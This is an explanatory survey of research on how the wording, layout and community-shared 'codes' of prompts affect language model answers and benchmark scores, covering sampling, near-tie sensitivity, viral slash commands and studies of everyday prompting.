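# Community Prompting Strategies for Language Models and Their Effects on Model Behaviour

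## What a prompt is and why its wording can matter

A prompt is the text a person gives a language model to get a response. It can be a question, a pasted contract with a request underneath, or several pages of instructions. People who use commercial products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini share prompts, usually claiming that a certain wording makes the model work better. They might share a phrase to add to any request, such as "think step by step" or "you are an expert in tax law", a long template with blanks to fill in, or a file of standing instructions. Reusable wording of this kind is called a prompt pattern.

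The promises are hard to check by eye. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so when a user adds a phrase and gets a better answer, the phrase may help on most questions, only on that question with that model, or not at all. Telling these cases apart requires measurement and some understanding of how a model produces text from a prompt.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and spaces, each with its own entry in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes how a transformer, the standard design, does this. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. A stack of layers then reworks these lists, and at each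 position the layers can use only that token and the ones before it. The final list at the last position, called the hidden state, therefore depends on the entire prompt. A final layer turns it into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Software then chooses one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats this several hundred times to produce a 300-word answer. The sequence so far is called the model's context. The calculation uses only the context and the fixed numbers set in training, so what the user meant can affect the answer only through what the context contains. The context includes the model's own earlier tokens, so one different word near the start of an answer can lead to a quite different answer.

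Chat products generally choose each token at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance. This is sampling, and it is the main reason one prompt can produce several answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If sᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. A lower temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, a higher one narrows it, and as T approaches 0 the top-scoring token wins every time.

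A model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0, which in theory gives the same answer every time. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times each at temperature 0. The share of questions the model got right on all 100 runs was about 18 percentage points lower than the share it got right on most runs. Comparing one run with a phrase to one run without it therefore gives only weak evidence about the phrase's effect, even at temperature 0.

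### What else is in the context

The user's message is rarely the only text in the context. The company or developer behind a product writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. Users can add custom instructions, which they save once and the product adds to every conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on higher plans. According to OpenClassrooms' *Customize ChatGPT to Your Needs With Custom Instructions*, ChatGPT adds the custom instructions before the user's message, and if the user has opened a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions), it adds both sets.

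The whole prompt reaches the model as a single string of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes how a program turns a list of messages into one sequence, with special tokens to mark who is speaking and where each message ends. In a small example that OpenAI publishes with the software for its open gpt-oss models, a developer's instruction to talk like a pirate and a user's greeting become one list of tokens, which the model continues. *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese translation of the guide to that format, explains that when instructions conflict, the system message ranks above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. (In this scheme the developer message holds what most people would call the system prompt.) The model learned this ranking in training, and nothing in the sequence itself enforces it.

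When people share a prompt pattern, it therefore lands in a different context for each of them, behind different custom instructions and, in different products, behind different system prompts, which companies can revise at any time. Users interact with a deployed model, meaning a model inside a product, with that product's instructions, settings and updates. The product can even determine which model answers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reviews OpenAI's account of GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends each request to one or the other, partly based on what the user has said they want. In such a system, a phrase asking for careful thought might help simply because it changes which model handles the request.

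### Why phrasing carries information

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Phrasing in that text varies with the kind of document. A question worded like an exam question tends to precede a worked answer, while the same question worded like a forum post tends to precede a guess, a joke or a complaint. A model has to use these cues to predict well, so the style of a prompt affects the style, and sometimes the quality, of the model's output.

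Early users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, wrote the beginning of a document whose natural continuation was the text they wanted, often with a few examples at the top. Developers later added instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, often with human ratings of the model's output. Afridi and colleagues describe the result as a move from "show the model some pattern" to "tell the assistant what you want". After this training, the response depends much more on what the user evidently wants and much less on whether the request looks like the first half of a suitable document.

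A model's answer depends on a prompt's tokens as well as its meaning. As Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) put it in *Mapping from Meaning*, the answer to a question is a function of its meaning, but training fits a function from token sequences to answers. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" have the same answer but share only some of their tokens. A model that had learned the function from meanings would give both questions the same spread of answers. Cox and colleagues measure how far a model falls short of this by splitting its uncertainty into two parts. Sampling uncertainty is the spread of answers when the wording stays fixed, and paraphrase uncertainty is the extra spread from changing the wording. Paraphrase uncertainty's share of the total is a measure of prompt sensitivity, which is how much results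 change when a prompt's wording or layout changes but the task does not.

A model can give consistent answers each time a prompt is repeated, yet answer differently when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models one fixed table of gene measurements and used two similar wordings to ask for a ranked list of twenty genes. For some models, the two wordings produced lists that barely overlapped, even when each wording produced almost the same list on every run. Five matching answers to a repeated prompt therefore show that sampling noise is low, but another wording might still produce a different answer.

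The two gene prompts did differ slightly in emphasis, as the paper acknowledges, and this problem recurs throughout the subject. Much of what people call better prompting is making a fuller request. If a user adds the audience, the purpose or the technical term for what they want, the answer should change, and that change isn't a quirk of the model. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variants, links steadier output to terms from the relevant field and explicit instructions, and explains that both narrow the possible readings of a prompt. The harder cases to explain are phrases that add nothing to the request.

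### Why near ties matter most

Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, A and B, and A has probability p. The odds on A are p / (1 − p). The log-odds L are the natural logarithm of the odds, and at temperature 1 they equal the logit of A minus the logit of B. Therefore p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L)), and A and B are equally likely when L is zero.

If the log-odds of answer A over answer B are 0.2, A has a 55% chance. A new wording that shifts the log-odds by 0.4 against A brings them to −0.2 and A's chance to 45%, so B becomes the more likely answer. If the log-odds start at 4, the same shift lowers A's chance only from 98.2% to 97.3%, a difference that nobody would notice without hundreds of runs. For small shifts, the change in probability is roughly p(1 − p) times the shift, where p is A's probability before the shift. This factor is 0.25 at a tie and less than 0.02 when p is 98.2%.

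So wording matters most when the model's top answers are almost equally likely. Lowering the temperature sharpens the contrast between the two questions. At a temperature close to 0, the first question gets answer A every time under the old wording and answer B every time under the new one, while the second question gets A every time under both. A user who saw such consistent answers to the first question would probably conclude that the new wording had some special power.

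Real models behave much like this. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) edited French multiple-choice questions by dropping apostrophes, dropping accents or swapping letters for their neighbours on the keyboard. They tested six open models. For each model, they took the questions it had answered correctly before the edits and sorted them into four equal groups by the gap in probability between its top two answers. The group with the smallest gaps held between 83% and 97% of the answers that went from right to wrong in five of the models, and 63% to 73% in the sixth and smallest, Gemma-3-4B. If the gap made no difference, that group would have held a quarter.

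In the same data, the edits lowered the log-odds of the correct answer against its closest rival by an average of only 0.06 to 0.22 across all questions, depending on the model and the number of edits. Among questions that flipped from right to wrong, the average drop was between 0.8 and 3.8. Larger drops are expected in this group, since a large drop can cause a flip, but the figures still show that a given kind of edit does not shift every question by the same amount, as it did in the simplified worked example. A few questions shift a lot, including some that were not close to begin with.

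*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) finds a related pattern in medical models that read images along with text. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. If rewording changes a model's answer to one question but not to another, entropy is higher for the first question about 82% of the time, so it is a useful but imperfect warning sign.

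### A formal account of the shift

The log-odds example takes the shift for granted. Why should two wordings with the same meaning produce any shift at all? Liu and Chu approach this by treating the model as a smooth mathematical function. Pick a layer, and let h be the hidden state there. The rest of the model takes h and returns the log-probability of some next token y, for instance the letter of the correct option. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states, h₀ and h₁. A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point by its slopes at that point, and to first order it gives

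log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, ∇ log p, lists how steeply the log-probability rises or falls as each number in the hidden state changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then puts a ceiling on the size of the right-hand side:

‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor is the overall steepness, and the second is the distance between the two hidden states. Rewording can have only a small effect if the steepness is low or if the two wordings produce nearly the same hidden state.

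Liu and Chu found that in language models, the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning move apart through the layers. In Llama3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, the distance between them grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The slopes became gentler, but not enough to keep the ceiling from rising. In an image classifier they trained, by contrast, pictures of the same class drew closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu also tried small changes to a set of open-ended instructions. Typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms. They attribute this to typos breaking familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, while synonyms leave most of the sequence unchanged.

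Liu and Chu also overwrote the hidden state from one prompt with the hidden state from the other partway through the calculation. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability had been 2.49, which means that one wording made the correct letter about twelve times as likely as the other did. Overwriting the state a quarter of the way through the layers cut the gap to 1.66, and doing so three quarters of the way through cut it to 0.73, or a factor of about two. This is weaker evidence than Liu and Chu claim. They take it as proof that the distance between the hidden states causes the sensitivity to wording, but copying one prompt's state into another's calculation should bring the outputs together on almost any theory of how the model works.

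The mathematics is also limited, because a first-order expansion is accurate only for small distances and the central finding is that the distances grow. The expansion drops the higher-order terms, so the ceiling strictly applies only to the straight-line approximation of the model. A high ceiling allows a large effect but doesn't predict that a given rewording will have one, although within each family of models a higher average ceiling went with higher scores on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether synonyms or changes in word order move the hidden state more. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the leading products.

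There is a further gap between this account and the choice of an answer. The formula follows a single token, but the choice between A and B depends on how the two move relative to each other:

change in log-odds ≈ (∇ log p(A | h₀) − ∇ log p(B | h₀)) · (h₁ − h₀)

If a rewording makes every option letter less likely by the same factor, the log-probability of the correct letter falls but the log-odds stay the same. This may well have happened in Liu and Chu's experiments, because some of their templates end with the cue "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, which changes how likely the next token is to be a letter at all. Part of the sensitivity they measured could therefore leave the answer unchanged. Their way of thinking about the problem is still sound. The effect of a wording depends on how far it moves the internal state, in which direction, and how steep the function is there,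 none of which a user can see.

### Average effects and question-level effects

If wording mostly matters when a model is nearly undecided between answers, and can change an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, then a phrase can change many answers and leave the total score unchanged. We therefore need to distinguish a prompt's average effect, which is the change in the score over a whole set of questions, from its question-level effect, which is the change in the chance of a right answer to one particular question.

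Meincke and colleagues opened each of their 198 questions with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's rate of correct answers differed by 61 percentage points between the two wordings on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over the whole set, they found no significant difference for GPT-4o. The extreme cases were picked from all 198 questions, so some of the milder ones may be due to chance, but gaps of 60 points over 100 runs per wording are far too large for that. The French typing errors also had effects that partly offset each other, on a smaller scale. With the heavier edits, Qwen3-8B's answers changed from right to wrong on 3.4% of the questions and from wrong to right on 1.6%, for a net fall of 1.8 points.

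Someone who tries a phrase on a single question sees the phrase's effect on that question combined with sampling noise. Both can be large, and neither is good evidence of the average effect across questions, which should be the basis for recommending the phrase to other people.

### Four things "it works" can mean

Researchers can measure a prompt's effect well without knowing what kind of effect it is, and people who say that a prompt works may mean any of four things.

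The weakest claim is that wording changes the output. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) study this effect and argue for keeping it separate from quality. They ask a model how the same two sentences are related, using instructions that stress either agreement or contradiction, and record which way the labels move. In a fact-checking task, they examine both the evidence the model selects and its verdict. A prompt can strongly and predictably affect these outputs without raising the score.

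A stronger claim is that a particular wording makes the output correct more often. Testing this requires questions with known answers and enough runs of each to separate the effect from sampling noise. Most controlled studies of prompt patterns measure correctness, because a computer can check it.

The claim may instead be that the output better fits the user's purpose. Someone preparing a slide may want three blunt sentences where a lawyer wants every exception, and both versions can be accurate. Fit can't be judged from the text alone, and the same prompt can work for one person and fail for another.

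Finally, the user may like the output more. This is the easiest of the four effects to observe and probably drives most recommendations, but it does not always accompany the other three. Users may prefer a fluent, confident answer with a mistake to a hesitant correct one, and someone who has just used a celebrated prompt may see an improvement even if the text is no better.

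## How users find, share and revise prompts

People traded prompts before ChatGPT existed. GPT-3 continued whatever text it was given, so a good opening was worth keeping and sharing. Oppenlaender (2022) writes in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* that "prompt engineering" originally meant writing such text for GPT-3. By the time he wrote, OpenAI's documentation offered 49 "recipes" for phrasing inputs.

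Oppenlaender mainly studied a community that formed on Twitter around programs that generate images from text. From October to December 2021 he followed its hashtags, joined its discussions and made 885 images with VQGAN-CLIP, a free program that was popular there. Members had found that certain additions to a prompt made the picture more attractive, and some called them "vitamin phrases". A typical prompt might end with the name of an admired illustrator and the words "trending on artstation", a reference to a website where artists show their work. Oppenlaender sorted what people put in their prompts into six kinds, including the quality booster and the "magic term", which is unrelated to the rest of the prompt and is added in the hope of a surprise.

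The phrases spread partly through guides and software. One guide recommended a template with slots for the medium, subject, artist, details and image site. The default settings of Disco Diffusion, another image program, included a sample prompt with two painters' names and "Trending on artstation", so new users started with techniques that other people had developed. People who sold their images sometimes kept their prompts secret, and Oppenlaender could study only the prompts that users chose to post.

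VQGAN-CLIP produces exactly the same image whenever the prompt and settings are the same, so a user can add one phrase and see how it changes the image. Users of chat products, by contrast, have to contend with sampling noise. Oppenlaender demonstrates the method by starting with "ufo landing" and adding "daguerreotype", then a forum's name, then an illustrator's. However, each comparison shows a phrase's effect on only one image, from one random starting point.

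### Libraries, forums and sellers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two lasting collections began the following month. Schulhoff (2022) and a group of volunteers started Learn Prompting, an online guide. prompts.chat (2022), originally called Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, is a library on GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code. It has more than 143,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and its maintainers call it the largest open-source prompt library in the world. A star takes one click and records interest, so the count doesn't measure whether the prompts work. Companies opened libraries too. In *Prompts for Work & Play*, the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram announced one with about two hundred prompts, from joke characters to technical tools, and invited outsiders to add more.

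A single prompt can reach a large audience within days on forums and social media. In October 2024 the writer Tom Morgan suggested on X that people ask ChatGPT for one thing about themselves that they might not know. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reposted this with the words "love this". The prompt then reached Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where a post about it had about 10,000 upvotes and 1,800 comments by the time TechRadar published *New ChatGPT prompt goes viral with Sam Altman's approval* (2024). Each person who tried it got an answer about themselves that nobody else could check. People who use chatbots for fortune-telling swap prompts in much the same way, and the claim that offering a model a tip improves its answers also circulated on social media.

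Some people charge for prompts. In *I almost paid 27 for Claude's secret codes*, a user describes nearly spending $27 on a list of short codes for Claude. Some shared prompts are meant to get around a model's safeguards.

OpenAI has since built sharing into ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's *Skills* (2026) introduces reusable workflows that users can pass to each other, and recommends them to anyone who keeps pasting the same template. Programmers similarly share instruction files for coding agents.

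### How "/human" spread

In 2026, one of the most popular kinds of shared prompt was the slash command, a label such as "/TLDR" that a user types before or after a request. One example, "/human", is supposed to make ChatGPT's writing sound less robotic. It isn't clear who first used it, but its later spread is fairly easy to trace.

Users had these labels before they began writing them with slashes. *ChatGPT's secret codes aren't what you think* (2025), posted that July, covers "ELI5:" (explain like I'm five), "TL;DR:" (too long, didn't read) and "Humanize:", each with a colon. According to *ChatGPT's Secret Codes* (Yelpin, 2026), people noticed at some point that familiar internet abbreviations gave fairly predictable results. By April 2026, when Yelpin's article appeared, "Humanize:" had become "/HUMANIZE or /HUMAN" and was one of more than 30 labels. An undated community post, *Hot Tip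 for Anyone Using ChatGPT*, lists "/human" first among a few "modifiers" that supposedly make answers friendlier or clearer.

Much of the spread was plain copying. In April 2026, datanexus-kr (2026) reposted a list of 32 shortcuts from one social media account, which had credited another. Two newsletters, Get Into AI and AI But Easy, published *32 Shortcuts That Change How You Use ChatGPT In One Line* with identical text, down to the advertisement, so they may share a publisher. The lists also moved between products. At least thirteen of the labels in AI Business Insights' *32 Claude Prompt Shortcuts* also appear in Yelpin's list for ChatGPT, including "/NO AUTOPILOT" and "/SYSTEMATIC BIAS CHECK", which two people are unlikely to have invented independently.

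Longer versions of the "/human" prompt circulated alongside it. *Here are 7 prompts that can humanize AI written texts*, a University of Pennsylvania page, credits a social media account for "Master Humanizer", a paragraph of instructions to improve rhythm and transitions, use less formal wording and make the structure less predictable. The paragraph is much more detailed than "/human", which leaves the model to infer what sounding human involves.

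Press coverage followed more than five months after Yelpin's list. On 28 September 2026, Tom's Guide published *I tried the viral '/human' ChatGPT trick*, whose headline went on to say that it "actually fixed robotic writing". Four days later, it published *9 'slash' commands to get better answers from ChatGPT* by the same journalist.

### Real commands and ordinary text

ChatGPT has some real slash commands, which make the product's software carry out a specific action, and their existence makes invented ones easier to believe in. OpenAI tells users to type "/canvas" to open a shared document that they can edit with the model. In June 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026), OpenAI added "/init", which creates a draft instruction file for a coding project.

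"/human" does not appear to be an official ChatGPT command. Yelpin explains that the slash activates nothing in ChatGPT and that none of the labels on his list are official features. The community post that recommends "/human" also describes its modifiers as unofficial. The model therefore interprets the label like any other text in the prompt. The label may well change the style, since "human" next to a request for an email is a fairly clear hint, but "make this sound natural" is a hint of the same kind. A fair test of "/human" would compare it with that plain request as well as with a prompt that doesn't mention style.

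Some labels are said to do things that text alone can't. Yelpin describes "/RESET" as resetting the working context and "/CONTEXT STACK: n" as making the model rely on the last n messages. Typing either label leaves the earlier messages in the context, where they can still affect the answer, although the model may give them less weight because the user has asked it to.

A user can also define a label. Yelpin recommends saving the definition in ChatGPT's custom instructions, for example that "/BRIEF" means an answer without an introduction or extra explanation. A browser add-on, Chrome Web Store's *Master ChatGPT with /shortcuts*, similarly expands "/poet" into a complete prompt. Someone who sees a good result from such a user and copies only the label will get a weaker version of the prompt, or none of it. A screenshot of the conversation would not show whether the label had been defined.

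In *I Tested 120 Claude "Secret Codes" Over 3 Months*, Bhamare tried prefixes with no obvious meaning, such as "L99" and "/godmode", on two Claude models, with three runs for each. He judged that about 70% of them did nothing meaningful. They might produce shorter paragraphs or bullet points, but the reasoning stayed the same, and "/godmode" only made answers longer. Seven prefixes, he says, consistently changed the substance. His separate post, *I blind A/B tested 40 Claude prompt codes*, describes a better test, with 12 to 20 runs per code and raters who didn't know which prompt had produced which answer. Again, seven codes changed the content, and the other 33 changed only how Claude sounded.

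Bhamare's results are informal, and he has a financial interest in some of the codes working because he sells access to his full list. Three runs are also too few to distinguish a modest effect from sampling noise. Still, his dismissal of most codes on the market is more believable than a seller's endorsement of all of them would be. His distinction between changes in tone and changes in reasoning is also useful, because a change in tone is visible in almost any answer, while a change in reasoning is hard to spot. Most codes seem to change the tone.

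Bhamare's explanation of why the codes work is less convincing. He says Claude's training data contains millions of conversations in which developers used them, and datanexus-kr's repost puts the number of appearances at hundreds of millions. Outsiders cannot check either figure. The explanation is reasonable for "ELI5", which has been common on the internet for years, but much less so for "L99". The user who nearly paid $27 asked Claude about the codes and concluded that they trigger nothing special in its software. That is probably right, but Claude's answer is poor evidence because a model has no access to the code around it.

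### How people revise a prompt

Most prompts are never posted to a forum. Someone writes a prompt, dislikes the answer, changes a few words and tries again. Desmond and Brachman (2024), in *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, studied this process at IBM using three weeks of records from an internal prompt-development tool, covering 1,712 users in August and September 2023. To observe sustained revision, they sampled sessions with at least 20 prompts, most of them edited, and analysed 57 sessions containing 1,523 edits.

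The average session lasted 43 minutes. Users typically spent about half a minute on a prompt before submitting it again, and most changes were small. The most common change was a rewording with the same or a similar meaning, sometimes as slight as changing capitalisation or writing a number as a word. Users most often edited what Desmond and Brachman call the context, meaning the examples, documents and questions inside the prompt. Descriptions of the task came second. Users edited instructions about the model's role or the length of the answer much less often, although these feature heavily in shared templates.

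Users often changed prompts in ways that made it hard to tell which change had helped. In 22% of cases they made several edits at once, and about a fifth of edits came with a change to the settings, such as a switch to another model. The typical session involved three models. In addition, 11% of edits undid or redid an earlier one. The share was 40% among edits to instructions on what to do when the model doesn't know the answer, 18% among edits to persona instructions, and 8% to 9% among edits to task descriptions. Desmond and Brachman suggest that people may have forgotten what happened on earlier attempts, or found that these edits had little effect or an unwelcome one.

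Even a user who changes one thing at a time can draw the wrong conclusion. If a model gives a good answer 30% of the time whatever the wording, a user who tries up to five wordings and stops at the first good answer has an 83% chance of finding one (1 − 0.7⁵). The last wording will look like the solution, but it would still succeed only 30% of the time on later runs. If the user posts it, people who copy it will make the same mistake. Earlier studies reviewed by Desmond and Brachman found that untrained people work by trial and error and overgeneralise from single cases.

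The IBM sessions from 2023 are an extreme sample of persistent prompt revision. The users were building prompts for business tasks on a platform that made it easy to switch models, and a casual ChatGPT user probably revises far less. Some of the models, such as Llama 2, are now very old. When the two researchers coded the same sessions independently, they agreed on only 70% of their labels.

### What people type when they aren't sharing a trick

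The most detailed evidence on how everyday prompts have changed over time comes from *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026), which samples 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025. All come from ChatGPT conversations that users made public with the product's share button. The study drew them from ShareChat, a collection of 142,808 shared conversations from five chat products, including 102,740 from ChatGPT. Of the sampled prompts, 462 from 2023 and 417 from 2025 opened a conversation, and the rest were later messages.

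The linguists Šekrst and Karlić coded each prompt as a speech act, an action a person performs by saying something. They first separated requests from purely social messages such as "thanks". They then recorded whether each request was direct ("Translate the song") or indirect ("I need this song translated"), and whether it contained a politeness marker. For requests to carry out a task, they also recorded whether the user named the action. "Summarize this article" names it, while "below is my essay" only implies a request for comments or corrections. The two linguists agreed on criteria using 100 prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 then labelled the whole set, GPT 5.5 made a second pass, and the linguists checked every label and corrected any errors. They did not calculate how often human coders agreed.

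Almost everything in the sample was a request, 97.7% in 2023 and 98.4% in 2025. The form of the requests changed considerably:

| Feature of the prompt | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 65.7% | 58.3% |
| Command ("Translate this") | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Question seeking information | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Task phrased as a question ("Can you translate this?") | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Fragment, or pasted material with no instruction | 8.2% | 16.7% |
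| Politeness marker | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| Action left implicit (task requests only) | 37.1% | 52.0% |

The last row has the largest change, 14.9 percentage points. Šekrst and Karlić interpret it as users learning how much the model can infer. Someone who would have typed "translate this to English" in 2023 might now type "to English". If the prompts were independent, the margin of error on the change would be about 5 points either way, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

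Later messages in a conversation more often leave the requested action implicit, since a request like "try again" makes sense only after an earlier message. The 2025 sample contained more later messages, which Šekrst and Karlić give as part of the reason for the shift toward implicit requests. It can't be a large part, because the shift would still have been 14.0 points if the 2025 task requests had had the same mix of opening and later messages as those from 2023. Among opening messages alone, the shift was 12.2 points. However, the claim that most task requests now leave the action implicit does depend on later messages, because 55.4% of opening requests in 2025 still named the action.

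The decline in politeness is less clear. The coding rules treat "could you" and "would you" as politeness markers, so a user who switches from "Could you translate this?" to "to English" counts towards both the decline in politeness and the decline in tasks phrased as questions. Polite prompts fell by 51 and tasks phrased as questions fell by 32, so the overlap could be substantial.

A bigger problem is that people chose which conversations to share. Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that people may prefer to share exchanges that went well or were entertaining. This could distort the trend as well as the percentages. The real sharing rates are unknown, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Half of all task requests are implicit in both years. In 2023, when models cope less well with terse requests, users share 6 out of every 1,000 implicit requests and 10 out of every 1,000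 explicit ones. By 2025 the models have improved, and users share both kinds at the same rate. The proportion of implicit requests in the public data then rises from 37.5% to 50%, close to the change that Šekrst and Karlić found, even though people write their prompts the same way in both years.

ChatGPT also gained many users between the two years, and the newcomers may write differently. Šekrst and Karlić accept that they can't separate this effect from individual people changing their habits. They also treat everyone in the sample as a non-professional user, on the grounds that shared conversations come from the general public. The data can't confirm this, and prompt enthusiasts have more reason than most people to publish their conversations.

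Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite pattern on the same measures in a preliminary sample of prompts associated with Reddit's ChatGPT forum. They report this result in one sentence, without figures. An appendix lists five forums from which they collected posts, including ones for Claude and for prompt engineering. They suggest that ordinary users may be developing a terse style and technical users a long, explicit one.

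The contrast may depend more on where the prompt appears than on who writes it. A prompt posted on a forum has to spell everything out, because its readers are strangers who can't see the rest of the conversation and want to reuse the text on their own tasks. The same person who posts it might type "shorter" to ChatGPT many times a day without ever sharing that prompt.

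## How much answers vary with wording and format

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by writing several versions of a prompt that ask for the same thing, running each version on the same questions and comparing the results. Published estimates of the effect range from under one percentage point to more than 70. The studies use different models and tasks, but much of the disagreement comes from how they mark the answers.

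### Measures of sensitivity

Suppose a model scores 70%, 72%, 74% and 80% on the same questions under four prompt templates. The spread is the best score minus the worst, or 10 points. It shows someone choosing a template how much the choice can change the score, but it depends on only two scores and tends to grow as researchers try more templates. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average, is about 3.7 points here. It uses every score, so it is a better guide for someone who picks a template without testing it.

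People also use test scores to choose between models, so researchers check whether different templates put the models in the same order. They usually calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and dₖ is the difference between model k's ranks under two templates. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. With four models, swapping the top two gives 0.8. When there are more than two templates, researchers average ρ over all the pairs. A low average doesn't always mean that wording has a large effect, since a shift of half a point can reorder models that are nearly tied.

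All of these measures use total scores, so they can't show effects on individual questions. Finding those effects requires comparing the answers one question at a time.

### Large effects from layout alone

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt and changed only its layout. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples and a question. They wrote a set of rules that could change the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing, and the numbering of options. They treated all the layouts these rules could generate from one original as equivalent.

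Running every layout on every question would take a lot of compute, so Sclar and colleagues built a search program called FormatSpread. It uses half its tests to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst. For each layout, it keeps a probability distribution over the layout's true accuracy, based on the results so far. To look for the best layout, it repeatedly draws a random value from every distribution, tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that layout's distribution. Layouts that do badly soon stop getting tested. With 320 layouts and 51,200 test answers, FormatSpread came within 1 point of the true spread on average, compared with 4 points when the tests were divided equally among the layouts.

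The main experiment used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random layouts for each. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In a search of 320 layouts with GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's main models, the median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

In one published example, a task with four possible answers, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain the 4.3%. The colons more likely pushed the model towards a label that was rarely correct.

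Sclar and colleagues also tested whether a good layout can be found by changing one detail at a time. They took series of three layouts, each one change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily. It did in 32% to 34% of cases, about the same as the 33.3% expected if the scores were in random order. Someone adjusting a layout this way therefore learns almost nothing from one change about the effect of the next. Layouts that suited one model were also only slightly more likely to suit another, which is a problem for anyone who recommends one template for every model.

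The effect of layout changes depended on the scoring method. Under exact prefix matching, which checks whether the model's output begins with the expected answer, 24% of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. Under probability ranking, which takes the permitted answer that the model assigns the highest probability, only 11% did.

Later studies extended the finding from layout to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several, including Mizrahi and colleagues' study of 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

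### Correct answers marked wrong

Suppose the correct answer to a question is option B, carbon dioxide. Under one template the model replies "B", and under another it replies "Carbon dioxide, because plants absorb it". Both replies are correct, but a program that checks whether the reply begins with "B" accepts only the first. If the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under either template, but gives half of those answers in words under the second, its score falls from 80% to 40%.

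Probability ranking avoids this problem, but it typically compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D immediately after the prompt. If a template leads the model to begin its reply with "The", the four letters share little of the probability, and the most likely letter may not match the answer the model would have gone on to give. Programs that compare the probabilities of whole answers also depend on how the options are worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) instead scores each option by its most probable paraphrase. On ARC, a set of school science questions, this narrowed the score gaps between language versions of the test by 1.5 to 2.5 points.

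Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that marking errors of this kind account for much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates that GPT-4o had produced by paraphrasing. They marked the answers first with each benchmark's usual automatic method, which was probability ranking for multiple-choice questions, and then with a model judge, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

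Under probability ranking, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, ranged across templates from 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, to 90%. The standard deviation was 28 points under probability ranking and 0.5 points with the model judge. For the four open models in the study, the average rank correlation between templates was also higher with the model judge, rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

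The paper also gives a range of 17 points for Gemma-2's judged scores, which can't be right. Twelve scores with a 17-point range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, but the reported deviation is 0.5. The deviation is more believable than the range, because Hua and colleagues got nearly the same value with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, careful marking by ordinary software was enough to make the results stable. The software recognised equivalent algebraic expressions, so it could accept a correct answer in any of several forms. It gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the model judge. A lenient judge could hide real differences by accepting everything, but this result makes leniency unlikely to be the whole explanation for the model judge's stable results.

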